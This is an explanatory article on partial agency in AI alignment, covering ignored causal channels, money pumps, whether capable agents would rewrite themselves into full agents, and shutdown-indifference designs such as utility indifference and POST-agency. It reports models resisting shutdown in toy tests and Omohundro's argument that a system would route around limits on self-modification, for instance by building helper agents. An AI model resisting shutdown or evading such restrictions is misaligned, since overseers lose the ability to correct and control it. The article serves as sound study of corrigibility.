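# Can agents that ignore some of their effects be exploited, and would they then change themselves?

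## What it means to ignore a causal channel

In decision theory and economics, an agent is anything that chooses actions by comparing their expected consequences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The textbook agent counts every consequence it can foresee, but many agents, real and modelled, leave some out. A wheat farmer plans the harvest as if it had no effect on the price of wheat, although every extra tonne lowers that price a little. A pollster publishes an estimate of the election result without considering whether publishing it will change how people vote.

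Both have an *ignored channel*, a route by which the agent's choice affects what happens but which plays no part in how the agent chooses. *Partial Agency* (Demski 2019), an essay on AI alignment theory, defines a *partial agent* as one that optimises through some channels and treats the rest as fixed. A *full agent* is an idealised agent that optimises through every channel by which it affects what it values.

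Other people may be able to profit from whatever a partial agent ignores, and an agent that notices the losses may start to optimise the ignored channel and so stop being partial. This matters to AI researchers who would like to build partial agents on purpose, such as a system that doesn't use its influence over its off switch, or one that recommends articles without trying to shape its readers' opinions. If losses reliably push such systems towards full agency, the design will not last.

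### The common form

Let $x$ be the agent's choice and $y$ some condition that matters to it, such as a price. The payoff $J(x, y)$ depends on both, and the condition responds to the choice: $y = g(x)$. A full agent solves

$$\max_x J(x, g(x)).$$

A partial agent looks at the current $y$, holds it fixed in its calculation, and picks the best $x$ for it. Then $y$ moves, since $g$ operates whether or not the agent attends to it, and the old choice may no longer suit. The agent comes to rest only at a choice $x^*$ that satisfies

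$$x^* \in \arg\max_x J(x, g(x^*)).$$

Such a choice is a *fixed point*: it is best given the very conditions that it brings about.

Calculus shows exactly what the partial agent leaves out. In a smooth problem, a small increase in $x$ changes the payoff at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial y}\, g'(x).$$

A full agent looks for the point where the whole sum is zero, while a partial agent looks for the point where $\partial J/\partial x$ alone is zero. The remaining term is the ignored channel. It vanishes if the choice does not change $y$ or if $y$ does not affect the payoff. Otherwise the two agents generally make different choices.

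### A seller who takes the price as given

Suppose one firm is the only seller of a good. If it sells $q$ units, the price is $p = 12 - q$ and production costs $q^2/2$, so its payoff is $J(q, p) = pq - q^2/2$.

If the seller treats the price as fixed, it expands until making one more unit costs as much as the unit sells for. That cost is $q$, so it sells $q = p$ units, which on the demand curve means 6. If it accounts for its effect on the price, it maximises its profit, $12q - \tfrac{3}{2}q^2$, and sells 4.

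| The seller | Units | Price | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats the price as fixed | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| counts its effect on the price | 4 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 24 |

The difference of 6 is the seller's *forgone gain*, the extra amount an agent would have earned by using the channel, whether or not anyone else gets it. The buyers benefit from the seller's habit, since their surplus (the most they would have paid minus what they did pay) is 18 instead of 8. But nobody tricked the seller, because the buyers only bought at the going price.

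The seller also sees no sign of a mistake. At a price of 6, selling 6 units looks right to a seller who takes the price as given, and next month's price will again be 6. Selling 4 units is the better choice, but it would look like a mistake to this seller, who would want to sell 8 units at the resulting price of 8.

The same gap turns up in machine learning when a model changes the data that it has to predict, as a traffic forecast does when drivers act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a model *stable* if no other model does better on the data that its own use produces, and *optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce. A model can be either one without being the other. A later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never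 refute the model even when another has a smaller loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the stable point is a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions, but that a problem can have several stable points.

Whether a partial agent reaches its fixed point depends on how it adjusts. A seller that starts at 4 units sees a price of 8 and jumps to 8 units, then sees a price of 4 and jumps back to 4, and repeats this cycle forever. If it moves only a quarter of the way to its new target each time, it sells 4 units, then 5, 5.5 and 5.75, and approaches the fixed point of 6.

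### Stop-gradient, myopia, directionality

Demski's essay brings together three labels for this pattern, two of which came from colleagues.

The term *stop-gradient* comes from machine learning, where training usually nudges a system's parameters in whichever direction raises its score fastest. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the stop-gradient as an operator that keeps a quantity's value the same but sets its rate of change to zero. Applying it to $g(x)$ removes the second term of the sum above.

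Demski's example is the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. He writes it as $a^* = \arg\max_a f(a, a^*)$. The first argument of $f$ represents what the player's strategy does directly. The second represents the effect of the other players knowing the strategy and adapting to it, which the player ignores when optimising. A player who ignores this effect misses out on possible gains in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a reputation for going straight more often than a single round would justify can win more, because opponents learn to swerve.

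*Myopia* describes the same player in a repeated game. If its strategy is adjusted only by how well it did within each round, the player gives up long-run reward for a better score now.

Demski's term *directionality* starts from the case of beliefs. When a belief doesn't match the world, an agent that seeks accuracy changes the belief, even though changing the world to fit would reduce the error just as well. The agent optimises the match in only one direction, and in this case the restriction seems desirable.

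The labels overlap but are not equivalent. A commenter objected that a myopic predictor, with no interest in future questions, might still influence the world to make its current forecast come true. Demski agreed and said myopia may be the weaker condition. He also calls the whole concept "probably confused" and concedes that it may be odd to count a myopic agent as partial, since a short horizon could be a preference about time. By definition, a full agent optimises every channel for what it values, so an agent that places no value on next year's rewards can ignore its effect on them and still count as a full agent in that respect.

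### Treating a condition as fixed is different from keeping it fixed

Causal diagrams make the idea of a channel more exact. They show the agent's decision, its utility and other variables as points, with an arrow wherever one directly influences another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) proves that, in diagrams with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. For the seller, the chain runs from quantity through price to profit. A seller that ignores this channel optimises as if the diagram had no arrow from quantity to price, although quantity still affects price in the world.

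Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose deliberately training agents in this way. They call some parts of the world "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what one wants for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Examples include a user's political beliefs and a market price, since deliberately influencing a price may be illegal manipulation. Their agent maximises only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate variable.

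Such an agent has no reason to change the variable or to hold it steady, but it may still change the variable a lot as a side effect. For example, the seller with 6 units to sell lowers the price from 12 to 6.

The outcome also depends on which value the agent holds fixed. Farquhar and colleagues use the value that the variable would have had under some default action. If the seller's default is to sell nothing, it assumes a price of 12 and makes 12 units. The actual price then falls to zero, and the seller loses its whole production cost of 72. If the default is 6 units, it sells 6 and earns 18. The fixed-point version avoids this problem because the agent takes whatever price it currently faces.

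### Blind and indifferent agents

Three channels matter most for the question of exploitation:

- **Later rewards.** What an agent does now changes what it can earn afterwards, and a *myopic agent* gives no weight to rewards after the current step or episode.
- **Prices.** A trader large enough to move a market may buy and sell as if its orders left the price where it was.
- **Beliefs.** A choice or an announcement can change what other agents expect, what the agent itself will later believe, or the very event that it is trying to predict.

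An agent can ignore any of these channels in two ways. A *blind* agent has a false model in which the channel is absent. An *indifferent* agent models the channel correctly but gives it no weight. Suppose a blind seller and an indifferent seller each sell 6 units, and each is asked what the price would be if it cut its own sales to 4. The blind seller answers 6, the current price, and the indifferent seller answers 8, but both go on selling 6 units. The forecaster that Treutlein and Hudson analyse is indifferent. It correctly works out how its forecast would change the world, but uses this only to make the forecast match the outcome, never to steer towards an outcome that would be easier to predict.

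Behaviour alone may not tell the two apart. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the example of a coin. One agent is certain that the coin will land tails. Another has ordinary beliefs about the coin but receives the same constant reward whenever it lands heads, whatever else happens. Both will bet on tails at any odds. (The equivalence holds for events that the agent cannot influence, so it carries over to coins but not automatically to prices.)

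If each agent stakes \$100 to win \$1 and the coin lands heads, both lose \$100. The agent with the false belief is worse off by its own standard, because it cares about money. The agent with the constant reward is not, because it gets the same reward it would have had without the bet.

### Money pumps, Dutch books and drains

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it worse off by its own standard than if it had refused them all. The standard case uses preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at \$5,000. The candidate prefers this to an associate professorship at \$5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at \$6,000, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because of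 the salary. The dean charges \$20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, \$20 to swap that for the associate post, and \$20 to swap back to the full professorship. The candidate ends up with the original contract and \$60 less.

This version fails against a candidate who foresees all three offers, because it is then sensible to stop after the first swap. Gustafsson also builds pumps that work against candidates with foresight. He insists that the victim must know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to somebody who knows more is no sign of irrationality. This condition matters for blind agents because their model is false by definition, so a trader who profits from them may have shown only that the trader is better informed.

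By this definition the sole seller is not a victim, because it earned 18 and would have earned nothing by refusing every trade. Gustafsson similarly says that giving an exploiter a free lunch is troubling in a different way from merely ending up with less than another sequence of choices would have brought. So a forgone gain, however large, does not by itself amount to a money pump.

A *Dutch book*, the betting counterpart of a money pump, is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. A *drain* is a series of trades that moves resources away from the agent without ever leaving it worse off by its own standard. An onlooker who counts only the money can't tell a drain from a money pump.

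An agent has *reflective stability* if, when able to rewrite its own way of choosing, it would see no reason to. Yudkowsky's entry *reflective stability* applies the property to particular aspects of an agent's thinking, each of which is stable if the agent would only build successors that share it. An agent could therefore have stable goals but an unstable way of handling prices. An agent is under *reflective pressure* when it can see, by its present standard, a reason to change how it chooses.

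### Two separate questions

Can someone exploit the agent through the channel it ignores? If so, does that give the agent a reason to optimise the channel?

Whether an agent can be exploited and whether it would change itself are separate questions. A seller that cares about profit and learns its own demand curve would gain 6 units of profit by changing, even though no one is exploiting it. The agent with the constant reward on heads can lose money to anyone who bets against it and never have a reason to stop. An agent that has fallen into a money pump might respond by refusing that kind of trade, which ends the loss, but it would still ignore the channel. Demski reports that he long assumed agents of every kind tend towards full agency, but came to suspect that learning often favours partial agents.

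A blind agent first has to correct its model. Once it knows that the channel exists, it is in the same position as the indifferent agent and has to decide whether to give the channel any weight. What happens next depends on whether the agent ignores the channel only in its calculations or also in its standard of success. If the seller judges itself by its profits and holds the price fixed only as a way of calculating, it will consider a profit of 24 better than 18. If its standard of success leaves out whatever it gains by moving the price, it will not count the extra 6 as a gain.

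## The case that exploitable agents will repair themselves

Some AI researchers have thought that nearly every capable agent is like the seller that judges itself by its profits, and has a reason to use an ignored channel once it understands the channel. On this view, ignoring a channel exposes an agent to losses, so an agent that can rewrite its own program will start optimising the channel.

### Removing every weakness

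In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to improve themselves, since a better algorithm helps with every later task.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's talk on the paper, connects self-improvement with exploitation. He counts a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His example here too is circular preferences. He adds that other agents have an incentive to find such weaknesses and take the agent's money, so markets and natural selection push agents towards rational behaviour.

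But Omohundro points out that both can only act on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now. A self-improving AI that examines its own program can look for all possible weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploits them, as long as the repairs don't take too many resources. He expects this process to end in a rational economic agent, which has consistent preferences and maximises its expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

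Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader version of the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment. He describes a traveller with circular preferences who pays \$50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up back in Berkeley, \$150 poorer. The traveller doesn't need to know any decision theory to see that this was a waste of money. An AI with the same fault might correct itself, but its programmers might also fix it, or training might remove it by reinforcing better behaviour. Yudkowsky concludes that strong and general optimisation should eliminate any behaviour clearly worse than an alternative that takes little computation to find. If people can predict a self-defeating inconsistency in an advanced agent, the agent should be able to find it too.

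In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales calls this argument "surprisingly simple", given how much it would reveal about machines not yet built. AI Impacts gives a weaker version in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), finding only a "non-zero pressure" towards consistency, and only for systems that are already somewhat goal-directed.

### From inconsistent agents to partial agents

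Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's examples involve agents with inconsistent preferences. But the seller who takes the price as given has consistent preferences, since it always prefers more profit to less. So the argument needs another step before it applies to partial agents.

An example in Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) comes close to supplying it. The example adapts the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambling. Most people prefer a certain \$1 million to a 90% chance of \$5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of \$5 million to a 50% chance of \$1 million. Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone with these preferences gets to play, and a switch sets the prize to either \$1 million for certain (A) or a 90% chance of \$5 million (B). Before the flip, A offers a 50% chance of \$1 million overall and B offers a 45% chance of \$5 million, so the person pays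 a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the flip lets them play, they now prefer the certain \$1 million and pay another penny to move the switch back.

Someone who foresaw the second payment would not make the first, because the switch would end up at A either way. So this loss depends on the person ignoring a channel, their own later choice, as well as on their inconsistent preferences.

Demski writes in *Partial Agency* that he used to assume "all agents want to be full agents", as a matter of both evolution and philosophy. He expected full agency to result from instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same useful means. Whatever an agent's goal, using one more channel of influence can help achieve it. Trying to build partial agents felt to him like fighting an "immense pressure toward full agency", and he assumed such attempts would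 fail.

### The argument in five premises

None of these texts sets out the whole argument for partial agents, but together they supply five premises:

1. Ignoring a channel leaves a gain unclaimed.
2. Someone else can claim it at the agent's expense.
3. The agent counts this as a loss.
4. A capable agent notices the loss and can change itself.
5. The change that stops the loss is to optimise the channel.

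If all five hold, a capable partial agent will start to optimise what it ignored. Suppose a middleman becomes the seller's only customer and resells the goods to the public. The seller accepts any price offered and makes units until the next one would cost more to make than that price. The middleman offers 3, so the seller makes 3 units, and the public pays 9 for each. The middleman takes in 27, pays the seller 9 and keeps 18. The seller's profit falls from 18 to 4.5.

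**The unclaimed gain.** The first premise has firm support, because in a smooth problem a partial agent at its fixed point could do better by moving a little in one direction, unless the term it leaves out happens to be zero there. But the gain can be tiny. If each unit sold lowers the price by $b$, so that $p = 12 - bq$, the seller's forgone gain is

$$\frac{72\,b^2}{(1+2b)(1+b)^2}.$$

At $b = 1$ this is 6, as before. At $b = 0.1$ it is about 0.5, and at $b = 0.01$ it is less than 0.01, on a profit of about 70. A wheat farmer with very little influence on the price would lose more by studying the market than by ignoring the channel. Under Omohundro's condition that repairs must not be too expensive, the farmer would then stay unchanged.

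Exploiters have a reason to search for agents they can exploit, which supports the second premise, that someone will claim the gain. Demski asks whether someone can't "always come along and do better via full agency", however the incentives are arranged, and says that a patient agent can money-pump one that heavily discounts the future. But the middleman could exploit the seller only because it was also the only customer. Several competing middlemen would bid the price back up to 6, and the seller would again earn 18. Any reason for the seller to change would then come from its own accounts, not from exploitation.

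**The third premise is that the agent loses by its own standard.** Omohundro builds this into his definition of exploitation. He also needs it, because he thinks that self-improving agents will protect their goals while they improve their methods. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and objects to them now. By the same reasoning, an agent that doesn't mind a certain kind of loss has no reason to make itself mind. The agent with the constant reward on heads is an example. Critics resist the argument mainly by suggesting that partial agents might have stable preferences of this kind.

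Omohundro allows some exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent makes itself value retribution and reveals this to others so that they will be afraid to harm it. This agent changes its goals to influence other agents' expectations, which are one of the channels that a partial agent may ignore.

**Noticing and changing.** The fourth premise rests on a link between capability and consistency. In a passage quoted in *Agency and Coherence*, Yudkowsky argues that a limited system is powerful to the extent that its parts together approximate an ideal utility maximiser. If so, an agent clever enough to be useful should be able to notice its own self-defeating habits. Omohundro also cites people's efforts to improve themselves, which supported an \$8 billion industry when he wrote. But *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses his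 argument, objects that people don't often try to become more rational, and that some give up cognitive ability for other pleasures.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example of a money pump, the victim is a diner with circular tastes in pizza. Any of the six consistent rankings of three toppings would prevent the loss, and he says the example doesn't show which one the diner should adopt. The seller could likewise restore its profit of 18 by dropping the middleman and dealing with the public again, while still taking the price as given.

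A defender of the fifth premise can reply that this repair stops only one middleman, while optimising the channel removes the weakness that the next exploiter would use and raises the profit from direct sales to 24. An agent that looks for every possible weakness, as Omohundro imagines, would have reason to prefer this more general repair if it is feasible and no narrower rule gives enough protection.

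### A shorter route through reasoning

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion without an exploiter in a comment on *Partial Agency*. He first describes an idealised way to produce a full agent. A learning algorithm outside the universe simulates all of history with the agent in it, scores the result at the end, adjusts the agent and repeats this until the agent can't improve. The final agent would not be myopic, because the score covers everything that ever happens. It would also account for what other agents believe about it, since those beliefs affect the score.

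Real learning algorithms can't do this, because they are part of the world they learn about and can't replay its history. They learn from fragments, such as single questions or single episodes, and treat the fragments as independent, so their calculations leave out any effect one fragment has on the next. Shah thinks this is the source of partial agency.

He doubts that it will last in a model that can reason, since such a model could follow the same argument he did and see what its training had left out. Shah adds the qualification that the model should move towards full agency if it is "actually trying to maximize some simple function of universe-histories". He means a model that ranks entire histories of the universe by a simple rule, such as the total number of paperclips ever made, and chooses its actions to get a history that ranks high.

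The condition serves as the third premise. If a model's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible over the whole of history, that goal includes next year's paperclips, however short its training episodes were. If training has taught the model to ignore next year, it will treat that habit as a flaw in its method. A model whose only goal is a good score on the current question doesn't meet the condition, and the same argument gives it no reason to change. Shah's argument therefore leaves open which kind of model training will produce.

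Demski replied that training can still favour partial agents as long as "the rules of the game remain intact", but he accepted that a very intelligent product of a selection process can change those rules, as humans have done with evolution.

### What it would mean for AI design

If the five premises hold for a system built to ignore its influence over its off switch, the design will work only while the system is too weak to notice what it loses because of the restriction, or is unable to remove the restriction. Tests on an early version would then be a poor guide to how later versions will behave, because the fourth premise can become true as the system is developed further.

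A restriction can fail in this way even without an exploiter. The entry *reflective stability* considers a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option it expects to be good enough. It will approve of a successor that is also a satisficer, but it may also approve of one that maximises, since it expects a maximiser's results to be good enough too.

Omohundro and Yudkowsky differ on whether designers could stop a system from changing itself. Omohundro thinks trying is hopeless. If designers deny the system access to its own code, he expects it to treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion to modifying itself, it may build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and make its changes there. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that designers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of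 computing power, while preventing it from modifying itself or creating other agents. He thinks a deliberately inconsistent design might be possible but difficult, because it would have to withstand both the optimisation that produces the agent and the agent's optimisation of itself.

He describes two other ways a flaw might survive. The flaw might not harm the agent, so removing it wouldn't be worth even a little computing power. Or the process that makes the agent capable might fail to remove that particular flaw, provided the agent's own reasoning doesn't lead it to remove the flaw either.

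Demski concluded from his earlier view that if partial agents tend to become full ones, researchers should mainly study how to give full agents good goals and rely less on restrictions to avert the risks. AI Impacts' weaker claim, that the pressure to change is non-zero, gives less reason to move away from restrictions. Such a pressure might undo a design within days or act too slowly to matter during the system's working life, and the argument from exploitation doesn't establish how fast it acts.

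## The case that ignoring a channel can be a stable preference

A judge may know that a harsh sentence would help her win re-election and still give the votes no weight when she chooses the sentence. If an adviser told her how many votes she would lose by being lenient, she could accept the figure without finding any mistake in her reasoning, because she doesn't want to win votes through her sentencing.

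Defenders of partial agents think an AI system could be like this judge. They therefore reject the premise that the agent counts what it forgoes as a loss. Such a system would stay indifferent even if it could rewrite itself, much as Gandhi refuses the pill.

A designer could build such a standard by writing an ordinary utility function in which the channel's effects cancel out, or by leaving some outcomes unranked, so that the agent has no preference about whatever the channel controls. An agent of the second kind does not maximise expected utility over all its options, so its defenders must first answer the claim that only expected-utility maximisers are safe from exploitation.

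### Does avoiding exploitation require a utility function?

Writers on AI risk have often said that "coherence theorems" prove this claim. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, at least in the sense those writers need. Such a theorem would have to show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none.

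Thornley went through the usual candidates. The best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, proves that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
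- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem does not show what happens to agents that break the axioms. Dutch book results involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley also finds that Omohundro overlooks Completeness in his derivation. Money-pump arguments remain, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose that an advanced AI might not satisfy.

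Several readers thought the error existed only because of how Thornley had defined it. One critic offered a small theorem: if an agent can put a price on every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can profit by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The critic agreed that the set-up assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. By the end they agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether anyone had made the error.

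Another reply was that nobody expects advanced systems to be perfectly coherent, just coherent enough that people can't rely on their inconsistencies to shut them down. That may be right, but it is a forecast that no theorem supports. An agent also has a reason to keep an exploitable preference, because removing it means giving up part of what it currently wants.

Bales examines the argument from exploitation as a prediction about AI. Riley Harris, summarising the paper, divides the argument into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximisers will do. Bales argues that all three are false, but he thinks we can learn about how to model advanced systems from the way the argument fails.

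The third claim matters most for partial agents. A utility function can assign zero weight to next year's rewards (an extreme time preference) or to profits made by moving a price, and an agent that maximises it is as consistent as one that values everything. So even a proof that advanced agents maximise expected utility would not rule out partial agents.

### Money pumps for incomplete preferences

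An agent whose preferences violate Completeness has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap* between some options. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg tests whether the agent is indifferent. An indifferent agent will take the egg and the dollar, because any improvement breaks a tie. An agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference, because the dollar doesn't settle how the egg compares with the album.

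A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers to swap both for the album, then to swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and end up with the egg but not the dollar.

Thornley's answer is that the agent should never choose an option it likes less than something it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album. A simpler rule, to trade only for something strictly better, would also stop this pump, but an agent following it would turn down the album even when a later swap would bring back the egg with *two* dollars.

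Gustafsson, who defends Completeness, objects that the egg with the dollar is no longer on offer when the second swap comes. The agent then has no reason to refuse the bare egg, and what it could have had earlier shouldn't matter. He uses this premise to build a stronger pump in which the agent's preferences compel every step. Thornley replies that his rule blocks the stronger pump too. He adds that he is predicting what capable agents might do, whereas Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires. Thornley points out that plenty of people let rejected options influence later choices, and that an AI with a good memory could do it more reliably. Gustafsson answers that plenty of people may be irrational, and that an agent could escape the pump just as well by completing its preferences.

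But for reflective stability, the agent only needs to have some easy way to stop the loss without filling the gap. Thornley's rule (a form of resolute choice, in which an agent's earlier choices restrict its later ones) is one such way.

Other critics suspected that the rule implicitly makes the agent's preferences complete, since an agent that has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album will then act as if it preferred the album to the egg alone. Thornley grants that an agent following the rule would behave as if its preferences were complete once it had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

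### Compensating an agent for shutdown

The most developed designs for partial agents concern shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post on training methods, cites several experiments in which frontier models resisted shutdown in toy settings. An agent that values what it could do later has an obvious reason to resist being shut down.

Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference* in 2010. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains the principle as giving the agent, if it shuts down, the reward it would have expected from continuing. Nate Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, analysed the idea in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

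The design works by a correcting term. Let $U_N$ be the agent's utility in normal operation, $U_S$ its utility after someone presses the shutdown button, and $a$ its action. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S + \theta(a)$, where

$$\theta(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a].$$

When the probability of a press is $p$, the action is therefore worth

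$$(1-p)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] + p\,\big(E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a] + \theta(a)\big) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a].$$

The result no longer depends on the probability $p$. Suppose the agent earns 1,000 coins if it keeps running and 10 if somebody presses the button. The correcting term adds 990 if the button is pressed, so both outcomes are worth 1,000 to the agent, and it won't spend a coin to protect or press the button.

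But the agent now also bets strangely. Somebody offers to pay it one coin if the button stays unpressed, and in return it must pay 500 coins if the button is pressed. The correcting term grows to offset the 500-coin loss, so the agent values the bet at one coin whether or not the button is pressed. It will therefore accept even when a press is almost certain. This is the same as Armstrong and O'Rourke's coin example, with a button press in place of heads.

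Thornley notes that agents of Armstrong's type act as if they were certain that shutdown won't happen, and this affects more than their gambling. They will make long-term investments even when they almost certainly won't be running to collect the returns, and they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command.

Timing also causes problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a naive version in which the compensation equals the value the agent expects once it has already reached the state where shutdown can happen. Such an agent may still avoid that state, or turn itself into an agent without a shutdown button. If avoiding the state is slightly worse for the agent, it lets the shutdown go ahead, so the outcome depends on small details of the situation.

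*Human Control* (2023) gives a variant, *causal indifference*, that deals with some of this. Let $H$ be the human's instruction, with 1 for "continue" and 0 for "stop". The agent picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E^{\pi}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + E^{\pi}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ is its normal utility and $R^S$ penalises it for failing to shut down. The notation $\mathrm{do}(H=1)$ means that the agent calculates as if something outside its control had set the instruction to "continue". It plans for both instructions, however unlikely one of them is, and gains nothing by influencing which one arrives. Because the second term covers its response to "stop", it also avoids creating helpers that would ignore the instruction. The accompanying proof does need an assumption about people: an agent that is indifferent to the instruction must leave the human in a position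 to give it when it is needed.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) takes the second approach and uses preferential gaps. A *trajectory* is a complete course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley's agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. They can have almost any preferences between two trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a POST-agent that collects coins prefers 11 coins to 10 if shutdown comes on Monday either way. It has no preference between 10 coins with shutdown on Monday and 1,000 with shutdown on Friday.

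Thornley argues that having no preference between trajectory lengths would not make this agent resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent never chooses between guaranteed lengths. Every action leaves some chance of every length, so the agent chooses between *lotteries*, or probability distributions over trajectories. For such choices he derives a rule called *Neutrality*. Suppose two lotteries, X and Y, give some chance to exactly the same lengths. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y given each of those lengths, and prefers X given at least one, then it chooses X.

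The derivation also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. He gives the example of an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you have no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the spin. Likewise, a POST-agent has no preference between lengths, so it won't give anything up to shift the odds between them.

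In his main example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip resisting it. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early (a 90% chance) and 3 if it comes late. If it resists, it makes 0 or 2 respectively, but the chance of early shutdown falls to 10%. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. But whether shutdown comes early or late, the agent makes one more paperclip by allowing it, so a neutral agent allows it.

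Thornley argues that this reasoning is correct for a POST-agent, although it looks like a well-known fallacy. In a case from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for \$10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not somebody smashes your windshield, you would rather not have paid. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because paying makes the smashing much less likely, and you prefer an intact windshield and \$10 less to a smashed one. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference between a long run and a short one.

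Neutrality gives no verdict when one option is better at one length and worse at another, as with most investments. Thornley therefore adds conditions that yield *Neutrality+*. Write $X_l$ for what lottery X offers if the length turns out to be $l$, and $u_l$ for the agent's utility function over outcomes of that length. The agent prefers X to Y when

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l) > \sum_l u_l(Y_l).$$

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the action, but the neutral agent leaves those probabilities out. Designers can scale the functions $u_l$ so that it acts as if the lengths had any fixed probabilities they choose, but it always acts as if it couldn't change them. The agent isn't myopic, since it will give up \$1 today for \$3 tomorrow. Thornley's definition of length counts only shutdown by a specific signal, so a neutral robot still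 waits for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road, to avoid being hit.

In the terms of the earlier examples, this agent is indifferent, not blind. Thornley thinks this is an advantage over giving an agent the false belief that shutdown is impossible. That belief might be hard to instil, or the agent might discover that it is false or distort its other beliefs to fit it.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce this kind of behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button made the game longer. Their reward function encouraged the agents to vary the game lengths they chose. The trained agents chose each length about equally often and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed. These agents could not rewrite themselves and nobody was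 trying to exploit them, so the experiments don't test whether a preference instilled this way would last.

### One coin for a 99% chance of shutdown

Suppose an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ earns 10 coins if shutdown comes early and 1,000 if it comes late. The chance of early shutdown is 1%. Someone offers the agent one extra coin in either case if it lets that chance rise to 99%.

| | Refuse | Accept |
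|---|---|---|
| Coins if shutdown comes early | 10 | 11 |
| Coins if shutdown comes late | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Chance of early shutdown | 1% | 99% |
| Expected coins | 990.1 | 20.9 |

Both options give some chance to both lengths, and accepting is better by one coin at each length. Plain Neutrality therefore implies that the agent accepts, however the designers have scaled the utilities, and its expected coins fall by 969.2. It would also accept if the gain at each length were only a hundredth of a coin.

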